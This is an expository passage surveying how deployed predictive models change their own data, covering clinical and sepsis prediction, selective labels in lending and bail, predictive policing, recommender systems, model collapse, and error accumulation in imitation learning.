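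Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for many combinations of treatment effect and group size to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models need extreme conditions. The treatments multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 0.4 and 2.5. This range includes the constructed radiotherapy example, in which treatment multiplies the odds of survival by 2.3 for patients with fast-growing tumours. Harmful self-fulfilling models occurred even with treatments that were beneficial on average, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

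The table of cases is hard to apply to a real hospital because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, models use many features, and AUC also changes for other reasons. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation. They prefer a randomised trial for new models.

### Calibration before and after deployment

In both examples, checking calibration would have shown that something had changed. The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 30% survived. It predicted that 40% of patients with abnormal blood tests would die, and 10% did. But the error was larger in the second example, where the rule saved lives, so calibration can't distinguish benefit from harm either.

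Good calibration throughout is not reassuring. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and also after deployment, using it has not changed how often the predicted outcome occurs in either group. If the model is calibrated on the old data, its prediction for each group equals the group's old outcome rate. If it is still calibrated after deployment, the same prediction equals the new rate, so the old and new rates are equal. The difference between them is

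new rate − old rate = (change in the share treated) × (effect of the treatment)

and this product is zero only if the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no average effect on the group. The model's predictions describe what happens under the old pattern of care. (A well-known pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.) If doctors use those predictions to improve care, they should stop being right.

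The theorem's proof assumes that each group has its own score and that the mix of patients stays the same. If two groups share a score, an improvement in one can offset a deterioration in the other, so the shared prediction stays correct on average. Outcomes must also not change for outside reasons. For example, a treatment could prevent deaths while a severe flu season caused as many others, leaving the model calibrated. The theorem also applies only to exact calibration. In a group of 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, chance alone can move the observed rate by almost two percentage points, so a calibration check could miss a treatment that saved ten of them.

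A model that stays calibrated after deployment can still be useful for treatment decisions if patients care about anything besides the predicted outcome, although van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is not. Suppose radiotherapy did not improve survival in one group of patients, and a hospital stopped giving it to them to spare them the side effects. The model would stay calibrated, and the hospital would have achieved its aim.

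Regulators increasingly expect developers to monitor medical software after its release. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency concentrates on monitoring predictive performance. A developer who follows this guidance could still miss a harmful rule or withdraw a beneficial one.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The accuracy of one hospital model for sepsis is hard to interpret in practice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. The first version dates from 2018, and hundreds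 of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and obtained an AUC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's account of the study, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, adds that only 12% of patients who triggered an alert went on to have sepsis. It attributes the discrepancy to Epic's developers identifying sepsis from billing codes and dating its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

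Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUC like this one might partly reflect a benefit of the alerts, if they led to treatment that prevented the predicted sepsis. This is possible but unlikely here, because the 2021 study excluded hospital stays that were eligible for alerts, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

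Kamran and colleagues asked whether the model identified patients before their doctors did. They scored each of 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre by the model's highest prediction up to a chosen cutoff. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. The earliest cutoff was the moment clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis).

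| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians acted before the patient met the formal criteria. The inputs to Epic's sepsis model included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already suspected an infection. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as Becker's reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. This is a form of leakage rather than a shift caused by the model's use, because it would have inflated the AUC even if no doctor had ever seen an alert.

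Clinicians' suspicion explains only part of the drop in the Epic model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because predicting earlier is also harder. The median record contained 22 clinical orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. About 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop may therefore come from the harder task, leaving about 0.06 that its use of clinicians' decisions could explain.

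The first version of the Epic sepsis model did little better in a study where alerts were live. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Only 15% of sepsis cases had an alert in the six hours before onset, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset.

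Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. Across 227,091 hospital visits, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 by health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently in the background. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Most of its accuracy therefore doesn't depend on those orders, although other inputs, such as nursing assessments, could still reflect a suspicion that staff had not yet acted on.

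Most alerts would still be false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). The University of Michigan had the lowest figure. Of every 1,000 visits there, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 163 of the 959 visits without sepsis (17%). A model with a high AUC can produce this many false alarms because sepsis is rare.

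### When an alert can change the label

Staff were receiving alerts from the new version during the 2026 study, which may have affected which patients were labeled as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a common research definition under which a patient counts as having sepsis only if organ function has worsened and clinicians have both taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics.

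In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with alerts, 150 would have met the study's definition of sepsis anyway. Another 50 have organ failure from other causes, and the alert leads their doctors to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution. Now 200 patients meet the definition, so the positive predictive value rises from 15% to 20%, although no one's illness has changed. Missed cases can also be left out of the count, because a patient with sepsis who triggers no alert and never gets antibiotics doesn't meet the definition. Alerts can also lower the model's measured accuracy, since early treatment may prevent the organ damage and make a correct alert look like a false alarm.

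Wong and colleagues acknowledge that changes in clinicians' behaviour may have inflated the model's accuracy. They suggest the effect was small because recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with historical rates at all four health systems, and because the new version replaced the old one without any other change to how staff worked.

Both points are reasonable, but they rest on comparing one set of alerts with another. If the first version's alerts were already prompting extra cultures and antibiotics, the historical rates would include those cases too. The total could also stay steady while recorded sepsis rose among patients with alerts and fell among those without.

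Better evidence comes from hospitals that hid the scores from staff, so no alert could affect treatment or labels. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, within the range from the four systems with live alerts, so alerts do not seem to be the main reason for the second version's high AUC.

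The same study is less clear about whether the model detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it. For Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues removed predictions made after the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed those made after the first lactate order. They nonetheless report no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition. However, a lactate order is often the earliest sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. In Kamran and colleagues' data, it came first in 47% of hospital stays.

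Even a prediction made before the formal onset of sepsis may come too late. In the survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, the median warning before onset was 7.3 and 10.3 hours at two of the health systems, but 4.2 and 1.9 hours at the others.

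### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Most of these AUCs use one score per hospital stay, although staff receive alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared scoring per stay with scoring per prediction on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The second version of the model again ran silently, without alerting staff.

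The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis. The prediction-level analysis used the highest score of the past two hours, updated every hour, to predict whether sepsis would follow within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

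Tuttle and colleagues give several reasons why patient-level scoring overstates the model's performance. It selects which predictions to count based on when sepsis began, which nobody knows at the bedside. It ignores false alerts that patients with sepsis triggered long before onset. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to trigger a false alert.

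The gap is smaller in some settings. Wong and colleagues obtained prediction-level AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a twelve-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.84 over eight hours. Both used locally trained models, while Tufts used the general one. The Tufts researchers also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Most sepsis at Tufts began within twelve hours of arrival, so a model can gain accuracy by giving higher scores early in a stay. Averaging the hourly AUCs removes that advantage.

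How a hospital delivers alerts also affects a model's performance. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one goes off, to avoid overwhelming staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting with the same model and patients, the AUC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alert, which muted the useful one.

### Evidence on patients' outcomes

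These AUCs do not measure whether patients do better when staff receive the alerts. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure deaths. The evidence on the first version is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model. After Kamran and colleagues published their results, a spokesperson for Epic told Becker's that other organisations had published evidence of a positive effect on patients.

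Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, by Cull and co-authors, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. They warn that the study relied on billing codes and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die. If staff also record sepsis in 50 patients with mild cases who would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls from 20% to about 13%, even though the same number of patients die.

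## Systems that decide which outcomes are recorded

A sepsis alert can affect which patients get the label, but in lending and bail, the decision determines whether there is a label at all. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail records. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime, the outcomes that bail risk scores predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named this situation, in which the labelled cases are not a random sample because someone chose them.

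### Why a random split cannot reveal the error

Suppose 1,000 applicants for a loan have irregular incomes. A loan officer talks to each of them and lends to the 200 who have a reliable long-term client, a fact that the bank's file doesn't include. 5% of these borrowers default. The officer refuses the other 800, 40% of whom would have defaulted. A model trained on the file predicts a 5% risk for people with irregular incomes, which matches the default rate among held-out borrowers with irregular incomes. The bank then replaces the officer with the model and lends to all 1,000. This time 330 default, 10 from the first group and 320 from the second.

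Splitting the file at random can't expose the problem because both parts contain only people the officer approved. Hoeffding's margin is still correct for approved people, and a larger file would only estimate the same 5% more precisely. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that developers want to improve. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring information that decision-makers had but the file omits leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

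Reweighting can't help with types of applicants that officers always refuse. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for this kind of data even when the data include everything the experts knew. They propose using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing labels. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but if they all shared a prejudice, the filled-in labels would reproduce it as fact.

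When a bank uses a model to decide who gets loans, overestimates of risk can last longer than underestimates. If the model estimates a group's default risk at 5% when it is really 15%, the bank lends, sees the defaults and can correct the model. If the model estimates the risk at 30% when it is really 5%, the bank refuses everyone in the group and collects no evidence against the prediction. Retraining then leaves the mistake in place, and the held-out score doesn't reflect it.

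### Learning from lenient decision-makers

Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants and lends to 7,000, of whom 350 default. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3.5%, if everyone the bank refused would have repaid, to 33.5%, if they would all have defaulted. More data will not narrow this range if it still lacks outcomes for refused applicants. Statisticians call this partial identification. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives results of this type for cases where the human decision-maker sees more than the algorithm.

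Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. Suppose the bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random, and the most lenient officer lends to 950 out of 1,000, of whom 76 default. The default rate among all applicants is then between 7.6% and 12.6%, apart from sampling error. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) derives bounds on a classifier's error from such differences, and gives conditions under which the data determine the error exactly.

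Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same differences in leniency to compare a model with human judges, a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 14 fail to appear in court. The court knows whether each of the 90 defendants released by the lenient judge appeared. The evaluator removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk and counts failures among the other 70. If there are only nine, the model has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This comparison doesn't require guessing what detained defendants would have done.

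This method works even if judges respond to things missing from the file, but it needs judges with similar caseloads. It can't evaluate a policy of releasing more than 90 in 100 people. The result also depends partly on the lenient judge, who had already detained ten people whom the model might have released.

### An urn model of police patrols

Where a police department patrols affects where it finds crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn has a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. The probability that the officer finds an incident equals that district's crime rate. If the officer finds one, they add a ball of the same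 colour to the urn. Ideally, each district would get patrols in proportion to its crime.

Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10% and the urn starts with one red ball for district A and one black ball for district B. The first recorded incident is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so A gets two-thirds of the patrols and the next recorded incident has a two-thirds chance of being there. In general, if A gets a share p of the patrols, the next recorded incident is in A with probability p, so on average A's share stays where it is rather than returning to one half. New balls change the share less and less as the urn fills, so the split eventually settles. With this starting urn, every final split is equally likely.

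If the urn starts with a red and b black balls, the final share of red balls follows a Beta(a, b) distribution. The distribution's mean is the starting share, a/(a + b), and its spread narrows as the number of starting balls grows. A department with 609 incidents on file for one district and 379 for another would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first, even if the two had identical crime rates.

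Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If n_A and n_B are the current numbers of balls, the chance that the next new ball is for A is

0.10·n_A / (0.10·n_A + 0.11·n_B)

With equal numbers of balls, this chance is 47.6%, the correct share. But once A's share of patrols has fallen to 47.6%, the chance is 45.2%. The chance is always lower than A's current share, so that share keeps drifting down. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the patrols.

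However, the long-run outcome can take an extremely long time to appear. Ignoring chance variation, A's count grows in proportion to B's count raised to the power 10/11. If the counts start equal, B's would have to grow about 31 billion-fold before A's share fell to 10%. Over any realistic period, two districts with such similar rates would behave much like districts with equal rates, and their split would depend mainly on the early records.

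The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two regions of Oakland, California, with 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.82 in the second. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. Over the 1,000 simulated days, the first region came to get nearly all the patrols, although its correct share was 56.7%.

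Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive regardless of where officers patrol. If these reports and the officers' own discoveries are weighted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula assigns the first region about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct share. The extreme result therefore depends on all records coming from patrols.

Their correction is to discard more of the incidents from heavily patrolled places. When an officer finds an incident, the department adds it to the data only with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose A gets 90% of patrols and both crime rates are 10%. In 1,000 days, officers find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The department keeps a tenth of A's incidents and nine-tenths of B's, so it adds nine from each district. If p is A's share of patrols and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the daily chance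 of adding an incident is p·λ_A·(1 − p) for A and (1 − p)·λ_B·p for B. The ratio of these chances is λ_A/λ_B, however patrols are split.

A department could apply this filter without changing its software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose program predicts crime from the type, place and time of past incidents. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the share of patrols sent to each district varied wildly under the usual version but fluctuated around the correct value under the filtered one. The filter relies on officers finding crime at its true rate in both districts. If both have the same amount of crime but officers search twice as hard in A and find twice as much there, the filtered data will still show A as having twice as much crime.

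### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined how inaccurate police records are to begin with. Lum and Isaac estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid of Oakland by combining a 2011 national survey of drug use with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

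Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to black residents' neighbourhoods about twice as often as to white residents', although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. They wrote that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime". This part of the study involved no feedback, because the patrols were hypothetical and added nothing to the records.

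To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Over the year, the gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other places widened compared with a run without the extra crimes. The simulation shows what the algorithm would do if patrols had this effect, but it cannot show that they do. It also leaves out any crime that patrols prevent. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland police turned down predictive software, so the simulation does not describe events there.

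Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's objection that it leaves drug crimes out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Others pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. Lum added that the feedback result doesn't depend on accurate estimates of drug use, and that reports from the public can be uneven too. That is true, but PredPol's choice of crimes still matters, because patrols add less to the record of burglaries that victims report themselves than to the record of drug crimes.

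### Field evidence on patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target boxes, 500 feet on each side, drawn up by either the algorithm or a police analyst. The map was chosen at random, and officers didn't know its source. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

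The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so did crime there. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

This is evidence against the idea that the algorithm made arrests more racially skewed than an analyst would have. It is only weak evidence about runaway feedback, because the maps alternated at random from day to day, and incidents found on one kind of day could enter the records behind both maps. A bias that built up over months could affect both and leave no difference between them.

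*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compared boxes that received patrols with similar places that didn't. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to the police, so Jabri could see where patrols would otherwise have gone. Being on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents, which officers have more discretion to pursue, also appeared to increase.

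Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter robberies, a prediction of robberies is partly self-defeating, and software trained on the new data will send patrols elsewhere. Software trained on offences that officers mostly discover themselves could produce the loop that Ensign and colleagues describe. Jabri also found that racial gaps in arrests widened inside the boxes. The gap for serious violent crime widened because arrests of white people fell, while the gap for traffic incidents seemed to widen because arrests of black people rose. So patrols could prevent crime and widen racial gaps even where they didn't make the predictions self-reinforcing.

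### Recommender systems

Recommender systems learn from what people click, and people mostly click on what the system shows them. Suppose a system shows song A to 900 people and song B to 100, and 20% of the people who see each song click on it. The log then contains 180 clicks on A and 20 on B. On held-out clicks, a model that always predicts A is right 90% of the time and one that always predicts B is right 10% of the time, although people like the songs equally. A third song that the system never showed has no clicks, so a model that recommends it scores zero even if everyone would have loved it.

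Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that such held-out data favour systems similar to the one that collected them. Their example is MovieLens, a film site whose public data many researchers use to test new methods. It recommends films based on the behaviour of similar users, so methods that do the same will probably score well on its data.

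They also simulated what happens when a system keeps retraining on such data. Each of 100 users had fixed tastes and chose one item at every step, based on how good it looked to them and its place in the list. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as good as the top item to be chosen. To measure how similar users' choices became, they divided the number of items both users in a pair had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They compared this with the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations, based on the users' true tastes.

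After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly too similar, but the effect was temporary. When the systems were retrained at every step, all except one that recommended at random made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and users did not enjoy the items correspondingly more. Users who got less out of their choices generally had more in common with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that the feedback loop is worst for people with unusual tastes.

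These results come from simulated users, so they show how the loop can work but not how large it is on a real platform. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record what they show users as well as what users choose. In a preliminary test, reweighting the logged choices to offset the system's influence made users' choices more varied and more enjoyable.

### Models trained on their own output

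Language models learn from text on the web, a growing part of which comes from earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) uses the term model collapse for the degradation this can cause. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about an obscure topic. Even if a model reproduces that frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 sentences from it will include none on the topic. A new model trained only on those sentences will then have no examples of the topic, and neither will successors trained the same way. The split in the patrol urn settled because old balls stayed in place, whereas here each generation's data replace the last, so chance losses accumulate until very little variety is left.

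Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training successive generations of a model, either replacing the earlier data with the latest generation's output or adding that output to it. In small language models trained on children's stories, test error rose when the data was replaced but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Dataset size did not fully explain the difference, because an equally large set of purely synthetic text still made the models worse. In a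 simple linear model, replacement adds the same amount of error every round. With accumulation, round i adds only about 1/i² as much, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error. Accumulation gave less protection to a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and its pictures lost details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that models trained on a mix of real and synthetic data generally remain worse than models trained on the same amount of purely real data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who study whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next. Keeping the original data can stop that growth even if more real data would have been better still.

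## Robots and vehicles whose errors accumulate

Police patrols and web text change a model's data over months or years, but a robot arm or self-driving car changes its own input within a fraction of a second, because every movement affects what its cameras see next. Engineers often train such systems by imitation learning, in which a policy (a rule that chooses an action in each situation) learns to copy an expert. They do this partly because showing a robot what to do is often easier than writing down a reward for doing it well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

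Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. A person drives while a computer records the camera images and the steering angle the person chose for each. The images are the features and the angles are the labels, so the held-out score measures how closely the policy matches the person on other recorded drives. Those drives contain only situations the person steered into. When the policy drives, its own actions determine the images, and a small error can take the car into situations the demonstrations don't include. This self-caused shift happens within a single drive.

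### How one error leads to many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step for as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached. In the worst case, the first error leaves it lost, and every later step is an error too. A first error at step 1 then leads to T errors in all, a first error at step 2 leads to T − 1, and so on. Each of these has a probability of at most ε, so the expected number of errors is at most

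ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If ε is only an average over the steps, the limit is εT², because the errors might be concentrated at the start, where they can affect the most later steps.

A policy that errs on 1% of steps and recovers at once makes one error on average in 100 steps. If it instead stays lost after its first error and gets every later step wrong, the chance that it is lost by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to about 37 errors on average over 100 steps. Over 200 steps, the policy that recovers makes two errors on average and the one that stays lost makes about 114. Both score 99% on held-out demonstrations, because the expert never gets lost and the test therefore contains no situations in which the policies differ.

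### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a way to collect the missing situations, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The developer then runs the policy, records the situations it gets into, and asks the expert for the right action in each. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

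After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a cost that exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate that the best single policy could achieve on all the situations the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The formula comes from handing the task from the expert to the policy one step at a time, which takes T handovers. Each handover adds at most u, and only if the two would have acted differently at that step, which happens with probability ε on average.

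If a good driver could always recover from a wrong turn of the wheel after five bad steps, u is 5. For an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the limit is then about five errors instead of 37. If a single error can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of T. A 1% error rate may also be harder to achieve, since the policy now has to be right in a wider range of situations.

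Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A policy trained only on a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. A policy trained with DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, a position it had never seen the expert in, while the policies trained with DAgger learned to get free.

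DAgger requires an expert to be available in every round. Its guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and more if each round provides only a few runs. Training also involves letting a partly trained policy act, which is dangerous on a road, though not in a game.

### When growth is slower or faster than quadratic

The quadratic bound is based on the error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, derived a better bound by considering whole runs. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of the candidate policies is an exact copy of the expert. A candidate that departs from the expert in 5% of runs has only a 0.6% chance of matching all 100 demonstrations, so training will probably reject it. The selected policy will depart from the expert in only a small share of runs, p. Even if it errs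 at every step of those runs, it averages at most pT errors over a run of T steps. Since p depends on the number of demonstrations and candidates but not on the length of the task, the expected number of errors grows only linearly with T.

This works if the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If each step has its own parameters, the number of candidate policies grows with the length of the task, and the quadratic growth returns. It can also return if the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, questioning the expert as DAgger does cannot improve the worst case. They still expect it to help in practice, and think the assumptions of current theory are too coarse to explain why.

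We can reasonably assume that a policy copies an expert exactly when it presses buttons, but not when it sets a steering angle. The learned angle may always be within a tenth of a degree of the expert's but never equal to it, so every run departs from the expert's at the first step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own.

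In a simplified example, a machine's deviation from its course halves at every step if nobody intervenes. The expert corrects by 0.6 times the deviation, which leaves a tenth of it on the other side of the course. A second machine is the same except that its motor is wired in reverse, so its expert gives the opposite command. The learner cannot tell which machine it has from demonstrations that never leave the course. If it picks the wrong expert's rule, it adds 0.6 times the deviation to the half that would have remained, so the deviation grows by 10% per step, or about 117-fold in 50 steps. The learner could safely do nothing in this example, but Simchowitz and colleagues construct their problems so that doing nothing would imitate the expert poorly. In those problems, any smooth, deterministic policy risks a deployment error that grows in proportion to at least 1.05^T over T steps, up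 to a ceiling. For 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130.

These are worst cases, and the same researchers identify ways to avoid them. One is to use demonstrations varied enough to cover the area around the expert's path. Another is action chunking, in which the policy plans a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before the next observation. But they prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

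Most robot policies now use action chunks. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) partly explain why chunks help. A policy that acts on what it saw k steps ago uses an observation that predates its latest errors. In their worst case, errors over T steps grow as 2^T for a policy that looks at every step and as (k + 1)^(T/k) for one that uses chunks or older observations. With 20 steps and k = 10, these factors are about one million and 121. On 90 simulated tasks, policies that looked at every step succeeded 69% of the time and chunked ones 89%. On several of these tasks, the two kinds had about the same held-out error, so held-out error did not reflect the difference in performance.

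*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) also found that errors commonly grew after a disturbance and that few situations could confidently be called stable. The robot's motor controller matters too, because it determines how far a wrong command moves the arm. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that held-out loss alone can therefore rank controller settings in the wrong order.

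### Causal confusion

A policy can also fail because it has learned the wrong reason for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light instead of from the pedestrian in front of the car. This rule also works on held-out drives, because the human driver's braking turns on the light there too. When the policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy has already braked, so it never starts to brake.

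As with Lipton's orange basketballs, a shortcut works on all the data from one source. But here the policy's own behaviour breaks the shortcut, even if the roads and pedestrians stay the same.

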